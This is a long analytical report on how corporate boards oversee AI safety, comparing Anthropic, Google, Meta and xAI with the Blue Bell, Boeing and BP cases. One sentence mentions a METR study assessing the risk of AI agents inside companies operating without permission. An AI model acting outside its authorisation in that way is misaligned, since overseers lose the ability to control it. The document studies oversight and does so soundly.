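On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own risk staff. They received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and can publish their findings without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees.

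Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish. A middle group sees more than SecureBio does and can publish without permission. An evaluator who needs permission to publish bad news has a reason to soften it.

This access addresses the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, because METR can talk to engineers, see raw results and notice a target that has quietly fallen from 98% to 90%. METR takes no payment from developers, though it depends on them for access and free use of their models.

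Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners permanently in large banks. The comparison overstates METR's powers. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement. Its value to directors depends on when they hear from METR. They receive published reports at the same time as everyone else, which may be after a launch. A private briefing before each major release would keep them better informed and would cost almost nothing.

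### Google's councils

Google keeps most safety decisions inside management. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff write a response plan when a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability, and internal bodies made up of managers and senior staff approve it. The framework names Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. It does not require approval from Alphabet's directors.

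Senior people at Google can therefore stop a release, and delegating that decision to them is efficient because they know the technology much better than part-time directors do. But members of a management council work for the same executives who want to release the product. In the three-line scheme, the councils do second-line work at best.

A worrying result at Google DeepMind also has to pass through a council, the laboratory's leaders and Alphabet's chief executive before it reaches the board, and each of them can reasonably decide that it has been dealt with. If it does reach the board, directors must also attend to competition lawsuits, advertising and cloud computing. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee oversees the company's major risks, but there is no public record of how often it discusses the results of dangerous-capability tests.

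The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated with Google for years for a separate legal structure that would give them more independence, partly because they thought one company should not control such powerful technology, and that Google had ended the talks. Anthropic's founders could write a trust into their company from the start, but a subsidiary like DeepMind can have one only if its parent agrees to give up control.

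In 2024 the investment firm Trillium proposed amending the charter of Alphabet's audit committee to cover AI explicitly, but shareholders voted the proposal down. The result is weak evidence of what most investors wanted, because Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each. Together they control just over half of all votes, enough to defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports.

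Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google has a highly profitable advertising business, so a late model would hurt the company but not threaten its survival. If commercial pressure were the main reason for neglecting safety, Google should find it easier than its rivals to delay a release. Google does allow some outside scrutiny. Together with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, it took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of AI agents inside these companies starting to operate without permission.

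### Meta and xAI, where one person holds the votes

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls a majority of shareholder votes. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's stock market listing in June concentrated power in Musk's hands.

When one shareholder holds most of a company's votes, the directors keep their legal duties. They can still demand safety reports, refuse to approve a budget and dismiss the chief executive. But the shareholder can usually replace them soon afterwards, so they can overrule the shareholder only temporarily. Beyond that, they can try persuasion, record their objections in writing or resign publicly. A public resignation may influence regulators and courts, but it also removes the most worried director from the board.

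Control by one person also makes shareholder votes hard to interpret. Suppose one person holds 60% of the votes and opposes a proposal for a board committee on AI. If the proposal gets 20% of the total, it has won half of the other shareholders' votes, even though the result looks like a heavy defeat. To find out what independent investors thought, a board would have to exclude the controlling shareholder's votes.

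Meta resisted for years when activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the subject, according to The Straits Times. The controlling shareholder could defeat the activists but could not remove the legal risk. This doesn't show that a safety committee would have prevented the harm, but directors who took the proposals as early warnings might have saved the company a great deal of money.

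Founder control can help safety, because a founder who wants to delay a model can do so at once without fearing a revolt by investors. Anthropic's founders defend their special share on similar grounds. At Anthropic, though, at least four of the seven founders have to vote the same way, and even then they do not choose the majority of the board. At Meta and SpaceX, safety depends much more on one person's judgement, which nobody inside the company can reliably correct.

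Less outside information is available about xAI than about the other developers. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by May 2024. METR does not name xAI among the participants in the early 2026 pilot. xAI has since signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. SpaceX's prospectus devotes about 38 of its 277 pages to risks of all kinds, compared with about 80 of 261 in Anthropic's draft, though a long list of risks does not prove that the directors are careful.

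In January 2026, before it joined SpaceX, xAI restricted its chatbot Grok from editing pictures of real people. Users had made sexual images without consent, and regulators in several countries had intervened. This was a change to a product already in use, prompted by outside objections, rather than a board stopping a release.

### What is absent and what is undisclosed

If a company says nothing publicly about its board's role in safety, the board may have no role, or the company may be keeping that role private. The explanation differs among the four companies.

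| | Does the board get the information? | Can it stop a release? | Public case in which it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Yes, on a schedule, but often after the decision | Yes, but it must approve only cases that rest on marginal risk | None known; its part in holding back Mythos is undisclosed |
| **Google** | Undisclosed | Alphabet's board has the legal power, but the framework leaves approval to managers | None known |
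| **Meta** | Undisclosed | In law yes, but Zuckerberg can replace the directors | None known |
| **xAI** | Undisclosed | In law yes, but Musk's control makes it unlikely against his wishes | None known |

Neither Anthropic nor Google's 2025 framework requires directors to approve every major release, since the published rules give that decision to others. Meta's controlling shareholder can replace a majority of the board. These arrangements are part of how the companies are run, so more openness would not change them.

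The last column is empty, but similar delays may have happened at any of these companies, since OpenAI's two formal delays became public only because of a court case. Each company could settle much of the question without revealing anything sensitive by publishing, for every major model, the date directors received the safety results and the date management approved the launch.

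## What published policies and laws say about boards

Outsiders usually have to judge an AI company's board by what the company publishes. Since 2025, new laws in Europe and the United States have pushed the largest developers to publish more about how they manage severe risks. These documents mainly provide evidence about the information link, because they set out who reports what to whom. They provide evidence about the decisions link only where they state who can overrule management, and none of them measures harm.

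### How one audit scores governance

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of twelve companies with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the companies' frameworks using criteria from a framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the comparison, so the scores partly measure how closely companies follow SaferAI's own advice.

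The audit has 65 criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A firm commitment scores higher than wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked the results for consistency.

Governance makes up a quarter of the total score and has six groups of criteria. OpenAI's result works out as follows:

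| Group of criteria | Weight | OpenAI's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 28% | 7.0 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 48% | 9.6 |
| Audit | 20% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Oversight | 20% | 45% | 9.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Transparency | 5% | 53% | 2.7 |
| **Governance** | **100%** | | **35** |

OpenAI's 45% for oversight is the average of 90% for its Safety and Security Committee and 0% for an oversight body outside the board, such as Anthropic's trust. The committee accounts for all 9 oversight points, and without it OpenAI's governance score would be 26%. The board committee counts for only 2.5% of the total score. Someone who thinks board engagement is the key to safety would give the committee far more weight and might rank the companies differently.

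The less well-known companies among the twelve include G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver from South Korea, Cohere from Canada, and Magic, an American start-up.

| Company | Board committee | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Culture | All governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 63% | 49% |
| G42 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 47% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 35% |
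| Microsoft | 10% | 25% | 50% | 32% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 23% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 21% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% | 58% | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 0% | 7% | 7% |

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's second place should be treated with some caution. Anthropic's figures are for its May 2025 policy, which it revised in February 2026.

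Companies explain how they decide whether to develop or release a model much better than they explain who checks the decision. Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for explaining how they decide, but seven score zero for internal audit and eight score zero for a risk officer. In the three-line scheme that banks use, most of these documents cover the first line, the people who make the decisions, but omit the third, internal audit.

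The criteria can also hide differences that matter to a board. Naver and OpenAI both score 90%. Naver's framework requires the board or its risk management committee to make the final decision before a model goes ahead, whereas OpenAI's lets directors review and reverse a decision but doesn't require them to act first. OpenAI also gets 75% for reporting risks to "senior management and the Board", but the reports that earned this score go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff.

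### Why better scores would be easy to get

A company that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. This is the widest gap in the audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow most of what they lack from banking, nuclear power and aviation, which have long had board risk committees and internal auditors.

For risk analysis, the same exercise gives only 39%, because nobody has done the work yet. All twelve companies score 0% on stating the risk they accept as a probability multiplied by a severity. A company could therefore set up a board committee next month and still have no agreed risk limit to give it.

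Revisions can also remove detail. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named the three councils that approve response plans. The next version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered the framework's score. They accept that the company may have changed nothing internally, but outsiders can no longer tell which body is responsible.

### Documents and conduct

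An audit of a company's documents cannot show whether anybody uses the structures they describe. For example, OpenAI's committee would have scored 90% even if its members had never met. The evidence that the committee has delayed models comes from Zico Kolter's testimony in court.

Scores based on published documents can make a company look better or worse than it is. xAI has the second-highest score for culture, partly because it wrote in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security". xAI also promised to share test results, but then released Grok 4 without the usual report. Anthropic scores 25% for a board committee because it named none in its 2025 policy, but its board now has a safety and risk committee.

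The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents, test results and incident records up to 3 June 2026, and five companies answered a survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

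For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, France's Mistral, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai failed. These grades are weaker evidence about directors than the label suggests, because three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing and the fourth covers the company's structure and mandate.

Both studies put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. They rank Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in opposite orders, but the three companies' governance scores in the audit are only four points apart. xAI comes first of the three in the audit and last in the index, whose panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. There is a similar gap between Meta's whistleblowing policy, which reads reasonably well, and its conduct. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company actively enforced an agreement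 that stopped somebody from criticising it.

The index also recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. According to the index, it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. The index's evidence predates the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pauses, so the grades do not reflect how anyone handled them.

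### A policy written for the law

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company meets its legal duties. The second is the framework California requires, and it also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for the European Union.

OpenAI's legal department runs the process for updating the policy and decides which updates are necessary. Seven officers or groups, including the general counsel and the head of safety systems, may propose updates, but the list does not include the board or its committee.

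Because of European law, a second board also has a formal role in overseeing risk. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, "exercise systemic risk oversight under this Framework for EU purposes". The framework does not name the directors, specify which reports they receive or give them power to stop a release. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, so the Irish board probably has less influence than the Safety and Security Committee.

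The legal duties have produced some improvements. OpenAI must reassess the framework every year, and if it finds that it has broken the EU's code, it must draw up a plan to fix this. It must also publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. This addresses a complaint in SaferAI's audit, which found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened commitments without explaining why.

### What three sets of rules ask

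The EU's AI Act is binding, but the code of practice that explains how to comply with it is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* expected it to cover only the roughly 5 to 15 companies with the most capable models. Each must publish or file a framework that describes "how systemic risk responsibility is allocated". Systemic risk means the large-scale danger that such models create.

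According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code divides this responsibility among five levels. The highest is either "the management body in its supervisory function", which in an American company is the board of directors, or "another independent body, such as a council or board". Executives are the next level. A company can fulfill the oversight responsibility by assigning it to a specific committee of directors.

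Of the three sets of rules, the code comes closest to requiring a board safety committee. But a company can choose a council outside the board instead, and overseeing a process is a weaker power than approving a release. The code's influence also depends on enforcement, which the Commission planned to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

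California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act does the same from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that legislators replaced much of New York's original text with California's. The two laws share their main clause on governance, which requires a developer to describe how it handles "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The clause mentions neither the board nor senior management, so a company could satisfy it with a monthly meeting of middle managers.

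California's law does mention directors in its rules on whistleblowers. Large developers must let employees who work on severe risks report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. This gives the ten engineers who want a delay a way to reach the board, but a warning they submit in January could still arrive after a launch in March.

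New York's final act omits both whistleblower protections and third-party audits, according to MultiState. It does require large developers to send a state office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The clause does not require developers to show directors the same summary, so a regulator could learn of a danger before the board does.

Both states can penalise a company that breaks its own published framework. New York also forbids materially false statements about complying with it, so a company that falsely claimed to hold quarterly board reviews would be taking a legal risk. But the deterrent is small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The hypothetical company would lose 300 times the new maximum by postponing its launch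 to May.

These laws also give lawyers a reason to make the framework vaguer, because a promise to brief directors on safety before every launch is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate governance."

### Companies that use AI

Surveys of large companies in general show that few boards pay close attention to AI. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* collects several of them:

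- McKinsey found that 39% of Fortune 100 boards had any form of AI oversight, such as a committee or a director with relevant expertise.
- Another report found at least one director with AI expertise at 13% of S&P 500 companies.
- In McKinsey's survey of directors, 66% said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI, and nearly a third said it was not on their agendas.
- The National Association of Corporate Directors found that 6% of boards had a committee dedicated to overseeing AI.

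Most large companies buy AI rather than build it, so these figures are not evidence about AI developers. A supermarket's directors may need to ask whether a chatbot leaks customers' data or whether a hiring tool is unfair, but they do not decide whether to release a model that could help somebody attack a power grid. If they neglect these questions, the harm is mostly limited to their own customers and staff.

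The surveys are better evidence that companies are struggling to recruit directors who understand AI. A law requiring such directors would add to the competition for them. Axios also cites an MIT study in which companies with AI-literate boards had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above their peers'. That result concerns profit, not safety, and successful companies may find it easier to attract such directors.

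### Requiring a safety committee by law

Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that state corporate law require AI start-ups to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would be independent directors and experts in AI safety. They would keep up with the risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular audits and hold management accountable for the results. The committee is modeled on the audit committee of a listed company, which oversees the accounts and includes a financial expert.

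Fan and Nguyen take the 2024 resignations of OpenAI's safety staff as a sign that the company's unusual structure had failed, and conclude that companies need an ordinary board with a compulsory committee. Their proposal would make the American laws much less vague, because a company could no longer comply without involving directors.

The paper discusses one objection, cost. Young companies need their money to build models, while the listed companies that already have such committees are much richer. The paper argues that the danger justifies the expense. Three directors' fees are trivial for a developer that spends billions on computing, but a start-up with 20 employees might find the audits expensive.

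Ensuring that the experts are independent is harder. Fan and Nguyen would recruit them from universities, AI laboratories and the private sector, and suggest listing candidates on the website of the venture capitalists' trade association. They also describe the venture capital world as one where everybody knows everybody else. An expert from another laboratory may work for a competitor, and the association's members invest in the companies that the experts would oversee.

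The proposal is also limited to start-ups, which would leave out Alphabet and Meta unless legislators defined the term very broadly. A company can usually move its legal home to another state, so a requirement in Delaware alone might drive developers elsewhere. If some rivals escape the rule, the competitive pressure to launch early remains.

The duties that Fan and Nguyen list also do not include approving a release. OpenAI's existing committee can halt a release, and its two formal delays suggest that such a committee can affect launches, but it did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Rules for banks are a better test of compulsory risk committees, because regulators have required these committees on many boards at once.

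A compulsory safety committee might lead the other directors to leave safety to its members. Once three specialists are responsible for safety, the other six directors of the invented company may feel free to judge the March launch on revenue alone. The law could reduce this danger by requiring the committee to present its findings to the full board before the board votes on a launch date.

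## Court records and accident inquiries: Blue Bell, Boeing and BP

Minutes, agendas and emails are better evidence of what directors read and discussed than published policies, which describe what directors are supposed to see. Companies seldom release these records unless a court or an accident inquiry forces them to, as happened after fatal failures at the ice cream maker Blue Bell, the aircraft manufacturer Boeing and the oil company BP. The records mostly show what information reached directors, although Boeing's also show some of what its directors decided.

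### The duty of oversight

Delaware's duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court said directors must try in good faith to ensure that important information reaches them. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the rule ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors breach this duty if they set up no reporting system, or set one up and then deliberately ignore it.

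Shareholders must prove that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, not just that they were careless. The 1996 court called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win. But the courts treat the failure as disloyalty, and Delaware allows companies to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019), then Delaware's chief justice, listed several claims that had failed even though the companies had done great harm. Citigroup had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and customers of General Motors had died. General Motors' shareholders lost because the company had a system for reporting risks to its board, and they argued only that it should have had a better one.

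The duty therefore covers only the information link, and only minimally. An AI developer whose directors receive a quarterly safety report has probably met most of the duty, even if the report is misleading. The duty also protects the company rather than the public. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf to recover its losses, so they might have little to claim if a catastrophe mainly harmed outsiders.

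### Blue Bell's good news

Blue Bell makes ice cream and little else, so contaminated food was the most obvious danger to its customers and its business. In 2015 its products infected eight adults with the bacterium listeria, and three of them died. The company recalled everything it sold, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff.

Blue Bell's managers had received warnings for years. In 2009 inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration saw condensation dripping into ice cream cartons at the Texas plant, and in 2010 they found another drip. Tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014.

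A shareholder, Jack Marchand, obtained the board's minutes. The 2014 minutes do not mention listeria. In April that year, a manager told the directors about "a good report" from a Texas environmental agency, and in September they heard that an outside sanitation audit "went well". The board met again on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials had told the company about contaminated samples, but did not discuss the problem. The first recorded discussion was on 25 February, two days after the first recall.

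A lower court dismissed Marchand's claim. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and regular reports from managers on operations, so the judge thought Marchand was complaining about how well the system worked. The Supreme Court disagreed. Strine reasoned that managers' compliance with food regulations did not amount to a system for informing the board. The board had no committee on food safety, no set time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers could pass on good audits and leave out bad test results without breaking any procedure.

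But better information might not have been enough. Once the directors knew about the outbreak, they left the response to management, and in March 2015 they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive, Paul Kruse. A year later they voted to take away his second job as chairman. Kruse threatened to resign, and all but two directors voted to give it back. OpenAI's board had a similar experience with Sam Altman in 2023.

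### Boeing before the crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders used their right to inspect company records to obtain more than 44,000 documents, then sued the directors. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) cites the case as evidence of how important that right is. The following account comes from the judge's opinion, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), which drew on the shareholders' complaint and the documents.

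Boeing had fitted the 737 with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in flight. A program called MCAS corrected this by pushing the nose down, but it relied on a single outside sensor that often failed. Boeing found in its analysis that a false signal could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react, but its engineers assumed pilots would take four seconds. The flight manuals did not explain MCAS.

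None of the five committees on Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled general risk, but concentrated on money and production and never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX. By contrast, six American airlines had board-level safety oversight. John Briggs, a former director, said Boeing's board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

Boeing's directors did not regularly discuss aircraft safety at full board meetings either. They sometimes heard about injuries in the factories, but managers decided what to tell them about the aircraft, and the managers' monthly summaries covered sales, deliveries and competitors. Boeing had an internal Safety Review Board, but middle managers ran it and it had no way of reporting to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the 737 factory told his superiors that he was hesitant about putting his family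 on a Boeing aircraft, but his warning did not reach the board.

In August 2011 Boeing's directors approved the 737 MAX and left its final specifications to the chief executive. According to three people who were there, the directors asked about the schedule, the staff, the choice of engine and the penalties in customers' contracts, but none asked whether larger engines would affect safety. Ocasio's attention-based theory would predict this for a meeting about catching up with Airbus. A standing agenda item on safety might have prompted someone to raise the question.

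### Between the two crashes

After the first crash, every director knew that a new aircraft had fallen into the sea. A week later, Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and chairman, told them by email that the fleet was safe. On 12 November 2018, The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS. A director forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg, who told the board that the article was false. The directors first discussed the crash together on 23 November, in an optional call with no minutes.

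They next met on 16 and 17 December. The agenda for those two days contained:

- **Five minutes for eight "watch items".** One was progress with the factory and supply problems that were delaying 737 MAX deliveries.
- **Five minutes for a legal memo.** It covered several matters, including the crash.
- **Ten minutes for compliance risks.** The accompanying report did not discuss the safety of the 737 MAX.

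The minutes suggest that the directors were mainly concerned with restoring production and profit. In February 2019, 13 days before the second aircraft crashed, they formally decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished.

Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy and Ocasio's concept of limited attention both fit part of this history. Before October 2018 the warnings never reached the directors. Afterwards the directors accepted a reassuring email from the man they were supposed to oversee, even though they also had an accurate warning in a national newspaper.

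Boeing's directors were not given the most important fact, the estimated risk of another crash. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that an uncorrected fleet would have a fatal MCAS accident every two to three years, and Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own assessment. Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the aircraft after the first crash. This is unusually direct evidence that information might have changed a decision, though Muilenburg had lost his job as chief executive and had a reason to blame missing information. The FAA also had the estimate and still let the aircraft fly until after the second crash, so the directors might have done the same if they had seen it.

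On 13 March 2019, three days after that crash, Muilenburg added "safety metrics" to his monthly report for the first time. They covered lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses among Boeing's workers. A board that had asked only for safety numbers would have been satisfied, although these did not measure whether the aircraft could fly safely.

Arthur Collins, a Boeing director, suggested a better approach to the lead director, David Calhoun. He wrote that the medical device company Medtronic used to open every board meeting with product quality and safety, before discussing finance or the share price. This is very close to the proposal to put risk metrics beside revenue forecasts. Collins thought the practice had made everyone at Medtronic take safety seriously, but admitted the effect was "hard to quantify".

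### A ruling on allegations

Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to go ahead in September 2021. She found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure: that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety, and that it ignored the warning from the first crash. She used Collins's emails as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

The ruling decided only whether the case should continue, not whether the directors were liable. At this stage a Delaware judge has to accept properly alleged facts as true and draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. The judge also assumed that if the company's records contained no evidence of a safety discussion, none had taken place. That is a fair rule at this stage, but directors also talk outside meetings, and minutes are often brief. Boeing's directors might have explained some of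 the gaps in the records at a trial.

The two sides settled for $237.5 million before trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021), the directors' and executives' insurers paid the money to Boeing. The crashes had cost the company more than $20 billion, so the payment covered little more than 1% of the loss. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that represented the shareholders, describes it as the largest cash settlement of its type in Delaware. It still seems a weak deterrent to individual directors, because they did not pay it themselves.

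The other terms may have mattered more. Boeing agreed to create a five-year programme under an ombudsperson, an independent official who hears employees' safety concerns. Associated Press' *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* reports that the company also had to add a director with experience in aviation or safety.

### Boeing's safety committee and the door plug

Boeing's directors had started to change how they oversaw safety before the lawsuit. In April 2019 they spent two and a quarter hours of a meeting on the 737 MAX and set up a temporary committee to study how Boeing designs and builds aircraft. Its chair, the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, was the only director at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions. In August the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, and by the end of the year the chief executive was getting weekly reports on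 concerns engineers had raised.

On 5 January 2024, more than four years after that committee was formed, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded its removal. In June 2025 the investigators blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

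The committee had not prevented a serious manufacturing failure, but it is hard to say how much it was to blame. Its minutes from those years are not public, so outsiders do not know whether the directors had heard about poor record-keeping in the factory. The door plug failure was an assembly fault, and a committee set up after MCAS, a design fault, could easily have given most of its attention to design.

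The committee met twelve times in 2024. According to Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026), the committee now gets a briefing at every meeting on how well the company's system for finding and controlling product hazards is working. Its charter lets safety and quality managers speak to the directors in private, and the ombudsperson reports to the committee twice a year. Boeing's *Corporate Governance Principles* require at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. Boeing once had none of the measures the proposal recommends, and on paper it now has nearly all of them.

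Boeing's recent results are mostly encouraging. The company made 475 unannounced product audits in 2025. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) reports that rework on the 737 and 787 fell by 30%, which is relevant because the door plug came loose after a repair during assembly. Another survey covered the employees who approve aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In 2022, 13.9% of them felt that somebody had interfered with their work, compared with 8.9% in 2024, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). An outside company ran the survey under FAA supervision, which makes it more credible than most of Boeing's figures, but 8.9% is still high for employees whose job includes refusing approval.

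Other numbers are harder to interpret. Employees' reports of safety and quality concerns nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, which Boeing attributes to growing trust. Staff may also have found more faults, or noticed more of them after news coverage of the door plug. A director who saw only the total could not tell these explanations apart.

Regulators' findings from the same period are less favorable to Boeing. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who held delegated FAA authority, to sign off on an aircraft that did not meet the standards so that Boeing could deliver it on time. These events happened before most of the recent reforms, but long after the board had set up its committee.

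It is also unclear whether the directors caused the recent improvement. After the door plug accident, the FAA limited how many 737s Boeing could build each month. Boeing says the regulator raised the limit in late 2025 because the company had kept its quality indicators within agreed bounds. For almost two years, Boeing could not raise production of its best-selling aircraft without meeting quality targets, which gave every executive a strong financial reason to care about them. The board committee, the new chief executive and the production limit all affected the company at the same time, and the limit alone might explain much of the progress.

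### Boeing's bonus formula

Boeing also changed what it pays people for. *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (The Advisors' Blog, 2024) describes the first revision, which followed the door plug accident, and Boeing's investor update describes the second.

| Year | Financial results | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, all three divisions | 75% | 25% operational performance |
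| 2024, commercial aircraft division | 40% | 60% safety and quality |
| 2025, whole company | 80% | 20% safety and execution |

The 2024 formula was a smaller shift towards safety than the 60% suggests, because that share included the employee injury rate and the delivery of 737 MAX aircraft that Boeing had built before 2023. Those deliveries bring in cash, yet a manager could have earned part of the safety bonus by making them.

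The 60% lasted one year. Reuters (2025) reported that more than 100,000 employees would share a single company-wide score, which Boeing says it introduced to unite its divisions. The non-financial part of the score is now smaller than in 2023, and it covers both safety and "execution", such as progress on business milestones.

The 2025 payout shows how little the safety part can matter. Cash flow contributed 76 percentage points, revenue 40, safety and execution 15 out of a target of 20, and earnings per share nothing, for a total of 131% of target. If the safety and execution score had been zero, executives would still have received 116%, before adjustments for individual performance. Boeing kept the single score for safety and execution in 2026.

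The long-term awards had sharper penalties. The payout on executives' 2024 performance shares would fall by a quarter if the company missed two safety deadlines by up to a year, and to nothing if it missed them by more. But the deadlines were for carrying out a staff survey and setting limits on when production needs a safety assessment, and a company can do both on time without making an aircraft any safer. The board also cut that year's awards by about 22%, to match the fall in the share price since the accident. This tied the penalty to investors' losses, so an equally dangerous fault that stayed out of the news would not have reduced executives' awards.

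The two years of pay formulas are mixed evidence of the board's influence. After an accident, the directors quickly made a large change to pay, but a year later they reversed most of it while the company was still working through its safety plan.

### BP's injury rate

Blue Bell and Boeing had no board safety committee when people died, so someone could argue that one would have helped. BP is a harder test of that argument because its board had a safety committee before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 and had already received a detailed warning about the company's safety figures.

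The warning followed an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and formed a cloud that caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP then appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries.

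The Baker Panel's report of January 2007 distinguishes personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and car accidents, from process safety, which concerns keeping dangerous substances inside pipes and tanks. BP had been reducing its injury rate for years, and the panel concluded that the company had wrongly taken this as a sign that its processes were safe too.

A hypothetical example shows how the mistake arises. American companies usually count recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 people. Suppose that a refinery's staff work 4 million hours a year and have 20 injuries, a rate of 1.0. Better gloves and handrails cut injuries to 10 and the rate to 0.5. Meanwhile, the managers postpone inspections of pipes and valves, and the chance of an explosion rises from 1% to 4% a year. Most years still pass without an explosion, so the directors see the lower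 injury rate and congratulate the managers on a record year for safety, although the risk of the worst kind of accident has quadrupled.

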